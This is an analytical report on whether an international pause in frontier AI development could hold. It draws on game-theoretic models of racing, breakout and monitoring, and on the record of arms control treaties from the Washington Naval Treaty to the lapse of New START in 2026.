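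Whether a shared danger prevents racing therefore depends on how governments weigh it against winning. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. For a state with almost no chance of winning, the lower threshold rises to about 4.2, because such a state gives up little by gambling. In this model, the states furthest behind are the most tempted to race.

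The model has two states and treats a pause as a temporary halt for safety, after which one of them still wins. It does not cover an open-ended pause, in which the leader would have to give up the prize as well. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, but this is an untested inference from Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also makes stability depend on how much a defector improves its chance of winning and how far the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe. Negotiators can influence both through the treaty's terms.

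### Why a state might refuse

A government might stay out of a pause because it doubts the danger, wants to be paid to join, or wants to win the AI race. Each reason calls for a different response.

A government that doubts the danger sees something to lose from a pause and nothing to gain. It is not free riding, because it does not believe that it benefits from other countries pausing. Evidence could change its mind, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger. They cite open letters, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This is weak evidence that governments are willing to pause, since the declaration did not oblige its signatories to stop anything. Pressure might work if evidence does not, but Barrett considers penalties acceptable only against free riders, and questions whether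 it is fair to force a country to protect something in which it has no interest.

Other governments might join if they were paid. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) found that identical states need no treaty to provide a weakest-link good, because each wants to match the others. Among unequal states, the least interested one sets the level for all, and a treaty without payments doesn't raise it. With payments, a treaty that includes every state can be stable if the total gain covers what each state could get by leaving.

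Suppose a pause costs each of three states 2.5 and is worth 10 to two of them but only 1 to the third. The third would lose 1.5 by joining, while the other two would gain 15 between them. Any payment from 1.5 to 15 would leave nobody worse off, so the third state has reason to hold out for much more than the 1.5 it would lose. With several such states, each could demand most of the gain, and the demands could add up to more than the pause was worth. The prospect of payment also encourages governments to appear reluctant.

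The superpowers faced a related problem with nuclear weapons. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes the spread of these weapons as many separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, and argues that the superpowers could design an optimal mix of threats and bribes to deal with them. A state that wants advanced AI mainly because its neighbour might build it may settle for a reliable promise that the neighbour will stop.

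A government that wants to win the AI race is the hardest to recruit, because a payment would have to match what it expects to gain by winning. Inspections and limits on its chips can lower its chance of winning, and a promise to share the benefits of safe AI can reduce what it would lose by coming second. It also has a reason to claim that it doubts the danger or only wants money, so other governments may misjudge why it is holding out.

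### What the Montreal Protocol did

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country eventually joined. Barrett argues that industrial countries stood to gain so much from a ban that each would have wanted one even if no other country banned the chemicals. But poorer countries had less reason to take part, and manufacturers could move production to countries outside the treaty.

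Members responded by banning trade in the chemicals with non-members. Caparrós and Finus explain why such penalties lead holdouts to join. Outsiders usually gain when a group that supplies a public good grows, so they have no reason to join. If members penalise outsiders, each new member can leave the remaining outsiders worse off.

Suppose that, in Barrett's example with b = 1, c = 2.5 and ten states, each member restricts trade with outsiders at no net loss to itself, and each member's restrictions lower every outsider's payoff by 0.25. With five members, an outsider gets 3.75 by staying out and 3.5 by joining, so it stays out. With seven, it gets 5.25 by staying out and 5.5 by joining, so it joins, and so do the rest. Full membership is then stable, but the treaty first has to reach seven members. Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states has ratified them, and Barrett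 suggests this rule mostly helps states coordinate.

The example assumes that restricting trade costs members nothing, whereas sanctions usually hurt both sides. Barrett argues that the threat was credible in the ozone case because members had their own reason to restrict trade. They feared that production would otherwise shift to non-members. When Russia, a member, threatened not to comply, the others implied that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. The protocol also included a threat to restrict trade in goods made with the chemicals, but members never needed to carry it out.

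The protocol also paid for developing countries' compliance. Barrett thinks these payments made the threat of sanctions fairer and shifted the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut emissions to getting them to pay. He argues that payments alone barely affect how much cooperation a treaty can sustain, because states still need a credible way to enforce it.

A pause could copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions fairly directly. MIRI's second draft treaty allows only members to own or operate AI chips, and the means of making them, if unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. If developers moved their training to countries outside a pause, members would have the same reason to cut off supplies as the ozone treaty's members did. However, chip-making countries would lose sales, and the threat of a cutoff would do less to deter a state that can make its own chips.

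A treaty could also create a fund for states that lose business by joining. The draft requires members to pay for the new agency's regular budget, but voluntary contributions would fund capacity-building and beneficial AI. That is a weaker incentive to join than the Montreal Protocol's payments, which covered the costs of compliance. If the pause took effect only once every capable state had ratified it, willing states would not have to stop alone, but any capable state could block the pause.

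Unlike the ozone treaty, a pause could not rely on leading states being willing to stop regardless of what others did, because each frontier-capable state fears that the others would continue. It would also have less room for exceptions. The ozone layer could recover while a small country kept using ozone-depleting chemicals, but a small country with enough chips could defeat a pause if one superintelligence is enough for a disaster.

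## Why an agreement between two rivals can still fail

Under Barrett's model, a pause is more feasible if it needs only the United States and China, because two states can always credibly threaten to punish each other for cheating. But the model doesn't account for the possibility that each rival may care more about staying ahead of the other than about what it gains from a deal, or that each may have too little time to respond if the other secretly resumes development.

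### Rivals who compare gains

Realists, the scholars who think that states compete mainly for power, have long argued that a state may reject a deal that would benefit it because a rival would benefit too. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), the political scientist Duncan Snidal agreed that this concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when more states are involved.

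Suppose a deal gives each of its two partners a benefit of *g* and gives nothing to anyone else. Each partner cares only about its lead over the average of all the other states. With two states, both gain *g*, so neither's lead changes. With three, the other two states gain *g*/2 on average, so each partner's lead grows by *g*/2. With five, it grows by 3*g*/4. With *n* states, it grows by *g*(*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1), which gets closer to *g* as *n* rises.

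An agreement also requires more patience when states care about relative gains. Suppose that each year a state gets 5 if it races while its rival pauses, 3 if both pause, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses while its rival races. If states care only about their own payoffs, the agreement can hold as long as they value next year at least half as much as this year. If they care only about their lead over the average state, they must value next year at least 65% as much as this year when there are five states and 78% as much when there are three, assuming that the states outside the agreement are unaffected. With only two states, they must value next year as much as this year, and no government is that patient.

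Snidal added that relative gains matter much less if the states did not face a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In the earlier weakest-link example, two states that both pause get 7.5 each. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state gets nothing and the paused state loses 2.5. A state would race to get ahead only if it minded its rival's gains more than three-quarters as much as it valued its own.

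A pause differs from a trade deal because its members have to give something up. If two states each lose *c* in military or economic power by pausing, neither falls behind the other. But if a third state does not pause, each of them falls behind the average of the other two by *c*/2. A third state that does not pause can therefore make the two rivals less willing to pause, even though its presence can make them more willing to trade with each other.

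In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a published exchange among Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist argument. Snidal responded with another proof that did not rely on the disputed assumptions, and again found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows.

A more serious difficulty for a pause is that states do not fear all other states equally. According to the Open University's course materials *China and the USA*, even realists who accept that states care about more than relative gains expect relative gains to matter a great deal when a rival is powerful and antagonistic. If the US government cared only about its lead over China, the number of other states would make no difference. If it gave China half the weight when comparing itself with other states, a deal worth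 *g* to both countries would improve its position by *g*/2, however many other states there were. Snidal allowed that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate, as two do in frontier AI.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that states compare percentage gains rather than amounts, and that new states now come from the break-up of old ones. On those assumptions, he finds that adding states often doesn't remove their worry that rivals will gain more. New frontier-capable states would not come from a break-up, but the point about percentages applies to AI. If a treaty let the United States and China each add a million chips, China's smaller stock would grow by a larger percentage, and American officials might see that as a loss.

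*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces concern about a rival's gains to the constraints states face rather than to fixed preferences. If so, a government would worry about a rival's gains mainly when the rival could use them against it later. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects that both sides of the debate over absolute and relative gains say too little about commitment problems, in which a state cannot assure others that it will keep a deal once it would gain by breaking it. Two states that both want a pause could still face that problem.

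### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The economist Li Gan models this commitment problem for a pause between a leading country and a follower. Either country might attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limit. The other then has a response window, the time in which it can detect the breakout and respond before it becomes decisive.

The follower in the model makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds to its capability at a speed that depends on its compute and on how much its existing models can help. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and stops when it catches up.

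Suppose the follower is 40 units of capability behind, its own research adds 1 unit a month, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. It advances at 5 units a month, so it is eight months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 16 months to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. After eight months, it is still 12.5 units behind and advances at only 2.25 units a month.

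If *a* is the follower's own research speed, *s* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *G* the gap when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + *sG*/*a*) / *s*.

Gan's baseline is the earlier case of a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other values to fit them. The fitted model also allows for research speeding up as compute and models improve. It implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, though nobody has measured that share. In the simpler version above, a twelve-month catch-up implies a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

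A leader could pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's simulations, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and continues safety research, and to 27% if both do, so the follower's participation adds little to a pause that short. An agreement helps by allowing a longer pause, and a two-year joint pause cuts the risk to 7%. However, these figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from the other's program. Without that assumption, the risk is 79% with a two-year pause and 99% with a race.

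### Why the response window shrinks

Neither country advances during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months, so the later the follower breaks out, the faster it can catch up. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. If inspectors took ten months to find a breakout, they would be in time to stop one that began on the first day but not one that began a year later.

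This result depends on the growth of compute. If the stock of chips were fixed, the follower's catch-up time in the model would not shrink as the pause went on. It would also start out longer than twelve months, because that figure assumes the follower adds compute while it catches up. A pause that also froze the chip supply would therefore give each country more time to respond than one that limited only training, especially in later years.

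### What deters a breakout

Gan uses four payoffs. As before, C is the payoff for a joint pause, T for an unanswered breakout and R for a race, but here they cover a whole round of decisions rather than a year. S is the payoff to a country that keeps pausing while the other advances.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
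| This country advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

The payoffs come from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the outcome is worth 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out successfully. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

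Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. With monitoring, the other country may discover the breakout in time and restart its own program, which leaves both with R. Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a breakout, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so a breakout does not pay if

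e^(−*mw*) × T + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × R ≤ C.

Rearranged, this is the deterrence condition:

*m* ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / *w*.

In the baseline, ln(2.2/1.5) is 0.383. With a twelve-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months. Monitoring at this rate would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough because a cheater would have a 68% chance of getting 3.2 and a 32% chance of getting 1.0, which averages 2.5, the same as pausing.

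Each country must also be willing to accept the cost of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27 × *m*. Neither will accept a cost greater than its gain from a joint pause, which is C − R, or 1.5, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 (the participation limit). The deterrence condition and the participation limit can both hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

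| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Each country's payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After two years, the countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would leave each with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so neither would agree to the monitoring.

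How long an agreement can last depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, an agreement can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. An agreement can last only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its program after a finding, or if compute doubles every three months rather than every six. If both countries make a verified commitment to do the same amount of safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

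Deterrence in this sense offers weak protection, because a government that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most either country would pay for. Even that maximum would catch only about half of breakouts begun on the first day.

The threat to restart must also be credible, which requires R to be greater than S. Gan's simulations use more severe risks than the baseline, with an 80% risk of catastrophe for a race from the start of the pause and about 2% for a three-year joint pause. With those figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so monitoring cannot deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so an agreement becomes possible at month 6.1, but it stops being possible at month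 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause brings so little benefit that the agreement fails almost at once.

Gan also assumes that a follower wins if it passes the leader's frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that advances throughout a three-year pause does pass it, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is much slower. A breakout by the follower is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example by bringing a military advantage.

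The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented, so the dates don't forecast how long a real agreement would last. The model covers only one round of decisions. Repeated rounds might make cooperation easier, and false alarms would make it harder. Monitoring costs only money in the model, but real inspections can also reveal military secrets. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when an agreement is possible, as in the weakest-link example.

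### When the two countries become more alike

Gan's baseline follower depends heavily on the leader, because its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. A follower with more compute catches up sooner, even if it is still six months behind, because its own research speeds up as compute grows and does not slow down as the gap closes.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
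|---|---|---|
| 2% (baseline) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | never |
| 100% | 4.4 | never |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two states wouldn't accept that much monitoring at the baseline cost, but they would if it cost half as much.

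China is probably further down this table than the baseline. On the Epoch AI figures given earlier, its compute is about a seventh of the American total when counted by location, or about 7% of the total for the five big American cloud companies when counted by owner. If both countries devoted the same share of their compute to frontier research, Gan's method would put the last point at which an agreement could hold between months 2.5 and 8. This inference is rough and relies on the same invented payoffs, but it suggests that the baseline of month 18.9 is too optimistic for the United States and China.

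An agreement is also harder to sustain when the two countries are equally capable, because a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can deter it. An agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a breakout must gain the equivalent of twelve months' progress at full speed to be decisive, an agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, it cannot hold at all.

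The division of the stakes also matters. Suppose the leader expects to win 60% of the control in a race rather than 50%. The follower's payoff from a joint pause falls from 2.5 to 2.14, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2, so the follower has more reason to cheat and is willing to give up less for monitoring. The last date falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9. It is month 10.8 at 55% and month 25.7 at 45%.

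A growing American lead in compute would give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but it could also make a breakout more tempting by persuading China that it would lose a race. Gan does not link the two effects, so the model does not show which would be larger.

### Adding a third state near the frontier

Gan models only two countries, so what a third would do has to be inferred. A third state that stayed outside the pause would not need to hide its work. Unless the other two could cut off its chips, they could stay paused only until it came close to overtaking them, which would take about a year if it resembled the follower in Gan's baseline.

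If the third state joined, monitoring would have to deter whichever member was most tempted to cheat, on terms that the least interested member would accept. A third member could make both limits stricter and would also change the payoffs. Suppose three equal states each expect a third of the control and every other baseline number stays the same. C falls to 1.9 and R to 0.6, while T remains 3.2. The response window then has to be at least 14.4 months, longer than the baseline follower takes to catch up, so no agreement is possible. The threat to restart would also be ineffective, because R would be no higher than S.

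A race among three states would probably be more dangerous than a race between two, as it usually is in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each state would therefore gain more from a pause, but a state that discovered a breach would have even less reason to resume development. If the third state were a close ally of one of the others and expected to share in its success, the contest would still have two sides, and the two-country results might roughly hold.

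A third state could also help by paying for inspections. If it paid half, the two leaders' inspection costs would fall by half, and in the baseline the agreement would last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. A rich state with no frontier developer could do this without adding another potential cheater.

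## What arms control treaties show about the number of parties

For a century, governments have negotiated limits on their most dangerous weapons, in groups ranging from two states to nearly every state. If restraint is easier with fewer parties, treaties with fewer members should have been easier to reach and lasted longer.

| Treaty | Parties | What it limited | How members checked | What became of it |
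|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | Size, guns and total tonnage of large warships | Spies and newspapers | Japan gave notice in 1934; lapsed in 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 3 negotiators; more than 100 others joined | Nuclear tests, except underground | Each state's own instruments | In force; France and China never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 5 recognised nuclear states, about 185 others | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors | In force; North Korea left in 2003 |
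| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 2 | Long-range missile launchers; missile defences | Satellites | SALT I lapsed in 1977; the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | 2 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections and satellites | The US left in 2019 |
| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | 2 | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections and satellites | START lapsed in 2009, New START in February 2026 |
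| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | 44 named states must ratify | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | Never entered into force |

The table shows no simple advantage to having fewer parties. Every treaty in it between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia has ended, while the two treaties still in force have more than a hundred members each. But those two require much less of the strongest states. The 1963 test ban left the superpowers free to test underground, and the NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. The treaties in the table that required great powers to destroy weapons had two members each, except the Washington Naval Treaty, which had five and required the largest navies to scrap warships.

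### Who had to agree

The Washington treaty is evidence that five rivals can agree on numerical limits to their arms. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar vessels, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) credits it and the London treaty that followed with holding back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. Japan, which had accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage, then withdrew. A pause that froze existing stocks of compute would also fix a ratio between rivals. Based on Epoch AI's figures for compute by location, China would have about a seventh of the American total, a much lower share than the one Japan rejected.

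Only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the Partial Test Ban. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The treaty survived without them because fewer tests meant less radioactive fallout, whoever else was testing, and because the three negotiators gave up little that mattered to their arsenals. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, notes that all the nuclear states kept developing new weapons through underground tests. An AI pause could not survive similar absences if a single holdout could ruin it.

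Negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban tried to include every capable state. Their conference required consensus, and when they failed to reach it, they took the text to a vote of the UN General Assembly. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), these are the states that have nuclear weapons or the means to make them. A pause that began only after every frontier-capable state had ratified would use the same rule.

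Thirty years later, 179 states have ratified, including 35 of the 44. Of the other nine, The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea as having done neither. Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. A rule that all 44 must ratify is hard to meet even when most governments are willing. If each state were 98% likely to ratify and decided independently, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 41%.

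Yet governments have largely behaved as if the ban were in force. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. This restraint is voluntary and under strain. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly and said that he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume only if Washington did so first. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told reporters that its sensors can detect even a fairly small explosion anywhere, and proposed that the United States, Russia and China ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). His proposal would narrow the immediate task from getting 44 states to ratify to getting three to do so, though six others would still have to follow.

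### How a third power undoes a two-party deal

A treaty between two states becomes less useful to them as a third state arms. The ABM Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building large defences against each other's missiles, ended for this reason. When President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, he argued that it stopped his government from protecting Americans against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke recounts. No such state had an arsenal close to Russia's.

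The INF Treaty had the same weakness, and the United States and Russia both complained about it long before the treaty ended. In October 2007 Vladimir Putin raised the possibility of leaving unless the treaty became global, according to *Russia* (2007), a note from the American intelligence firm Stratfor. Two weeks later, in a *Joint United States-Russian Statement* (2007) to the United Nations, the two governments observed that a growing number of countries were acquiring the missiles the treaty banned, while it bound only a few states. They invited the others to give up theirs, but no other missile power did.

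The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 because, it said, Russia had tested and deployed a banned cruise missile. China, which had never been a party, had by then deployed large numbers of missiles in the banned range. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, estimated that a third to a half of China's ballistic missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it (The Washington Times, 2018). On the day of withdrawal, the US defence secretary said he wanted to place missiles of this type in Europe and Asia, ideally as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control, adds in *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) that neither the United States nor Russia had seriously tried to save the treaty.

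How much China mattered to the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty is hard to judge. Bolton said that Russia's violations made Trump act, and a two-party treaty that one party is breaking may well collapse without a third party's influence. But Bolton had argued for leaving since 2014, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* reports that supporters of leaving also wanted to respond to China's missiles. It adds that others objected that withdrawal rewarded Russia, which wanted to be rid of the treaty. Most likely, Russia's cheating provided the grounds for leaving, and China's missiles made staying less valuable.

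China mattered more to the fate of New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. In 2019 Bolton called an extension unlikely, partly because the treaty did not limit China's arsenal. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that President Biden extended it anyway in 2021, for five years and without conditions. By then inspections had stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

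Before New START expired on 5 February 2026, Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump declined and asked for a new treaty that would include China. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 in the previous six years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). So China had become a reason to let the limits lapse while its whole stockpile was still well under half the number of warheads that the United States or Russia was allowed to deploy. A third state could similarly unsettle an AI pause between the United States and China long before it reached the frontier, if either country expected its capabilities to keep growing.

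Bringing a third state into arms control talks leads to demands for a fourth and fifth. NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'* describes an example in Geneva the day after New START expired. Each government wanted a group just large enough to bind its own rivals. The American delegate wanted China in any new agreement. China's ambassador declined "at this stage" and said that the states with the largest arsenals should disarm first. Russia's ambassador wanted Britain and France included, and Britain's replied that talks should focus on the United States, Russia and China.

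### What has happened since New START expired

Washington and Moscow agreed within a day that they needed new talks, and Russian officials said they no longer considered themselves bound. Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends* reports that the White House spokeswoman answered "Not to my knowledge" when reporters asked whether the two sides would keep to the old limits in the meantime.

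Later in February, American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations separately in Geneva, and one of the Americans called talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council the natural next step. China's ambassador said that expecting his country to join three-way talks was not "fair, reasonable or realistic", according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. Trump again called for three-way negotiations after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026).

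The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set out no steps towards limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points to a possible shift in China's position, since Xi's published remarks left out its usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump, however, told Fox News that China would stop building only if he cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

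As of December 2026 there are no negotiations on limits in any format. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear states have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces, a modest version of a pause, while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

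The number of parties is a poor explanation for all of this, because two-party talks also failed over the same years. American and Chinese officials last met specifically on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined a second meeting to protest American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off its strategic talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Why states refuse inspections

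Coe and Vaynman's explanation for failed arms control starts with inspections, not the number of parties. A state can always prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors go everywhere, so fear of cheating cannot be the only obstacle. But inspectors who learn enough to reassure a rival also learn things that would help the rival attack or win an arms race. An agreement has to deter cheating without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

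In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other may respond with war or by arming itself. Let λ be the chance that one period's secret effort succeeds, *k* the cost of that effort, and *G* what the cheater gains if it succeeds. Let *S* be what the two states save by having a deal, which is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. Finally, let τ be the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded. Leaving aside the small discount on the next period, a deal can deter cheating if

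[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The cheater loses the reward if it is caught, or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success each period, the other state must be able to detect at least 17% of failed efforts to deter cheating. If the chance is 20%, it must detect at least 44%. If inspections good enough to detect more than 30% would expose so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal, then a deal can limit only the slower weapon. As an AI follower needs less time to catch up with a paused leader, it moves from the first case towards the second.

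Gan's model of a pause reached a limit because monitoring became too expensive. Coe and Vaynman treat the money spent on inspectors as negligible and count only the secrets lost through monitoring. In their model, a deal would always be possible if there were no secrets to lose, however quickly a cheater could arm.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests the idea on three cases. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. Limiting aircraft required inspections, since civilian factories could switch to making bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it wanted to keep that secret.

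During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972 once satellites could count launchers. INF missiles were mobile, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. American negotiators first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

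The third case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still kept UN inspectors away from its presidential palaces and security offices. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams, and Saddam Hussein feared the inspectors would help overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, which makes the trade-off important. But they selected the cases, and other explanations fit some of them. For example, Japan and Germany abandoned their naval limits because their politics changed, rather than because inspections revealed too much.

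Coe and Vaynman's model has only two states, so the effect of additional members has to be inferred. Where spies and satellites are enough to verify compliance, the number of members should make little difference, as the five naval powers found. Where inspectors are necessary, every extra member is another government that might misuse what the inspectors learn. In the 1930s, Britain worried partly that if France saw how few arms Britain had, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A treaty between Britain and Germany alone would not have raised this problem. But a large membership can support a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman suggest this as a way around the trade-off, but warn that states must trust the inspectorate not to leak, which is harder after spies penetrated the UN teams in Iraq.

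For an AI pause, what governments limit probably matters more than how many of them sign. A very large data centre resembles a battleship, since it takes months or years to build and is hard to hide. Research, or the work chips do inside a permitted data centre, is closer to the aircraft industry. Inspectors examining that work might also see military projects and commercial secrets on the same machines, which would give two states as much reason as ten to keep inspectors out.

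### Restraint run by a few

The NPT recognises five nuclear states, the ones that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

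President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American promises of protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for them, but almost no country has tried to leave the treaty.

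The treaty relies on a smaller group of countries that control nuclear supplies. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven exporting countries, including both superpowers, began meeting to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group has no treaty of its own and no power to punish. Members adopt common guidelines by consensus, and each enforces them through its own export laws. Since 1992 the guidelines have made most nuclear sales to non-nuclear states conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear sites.

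The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a coalition that controls the supply of AI chips. Two Cold War rivals ran it together for years, which suggests that a few suppliers can cooperate on denying others a technology even when they distrust each other. But suppliers can also make exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008 the members exempted India from the rule on inspections at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner.

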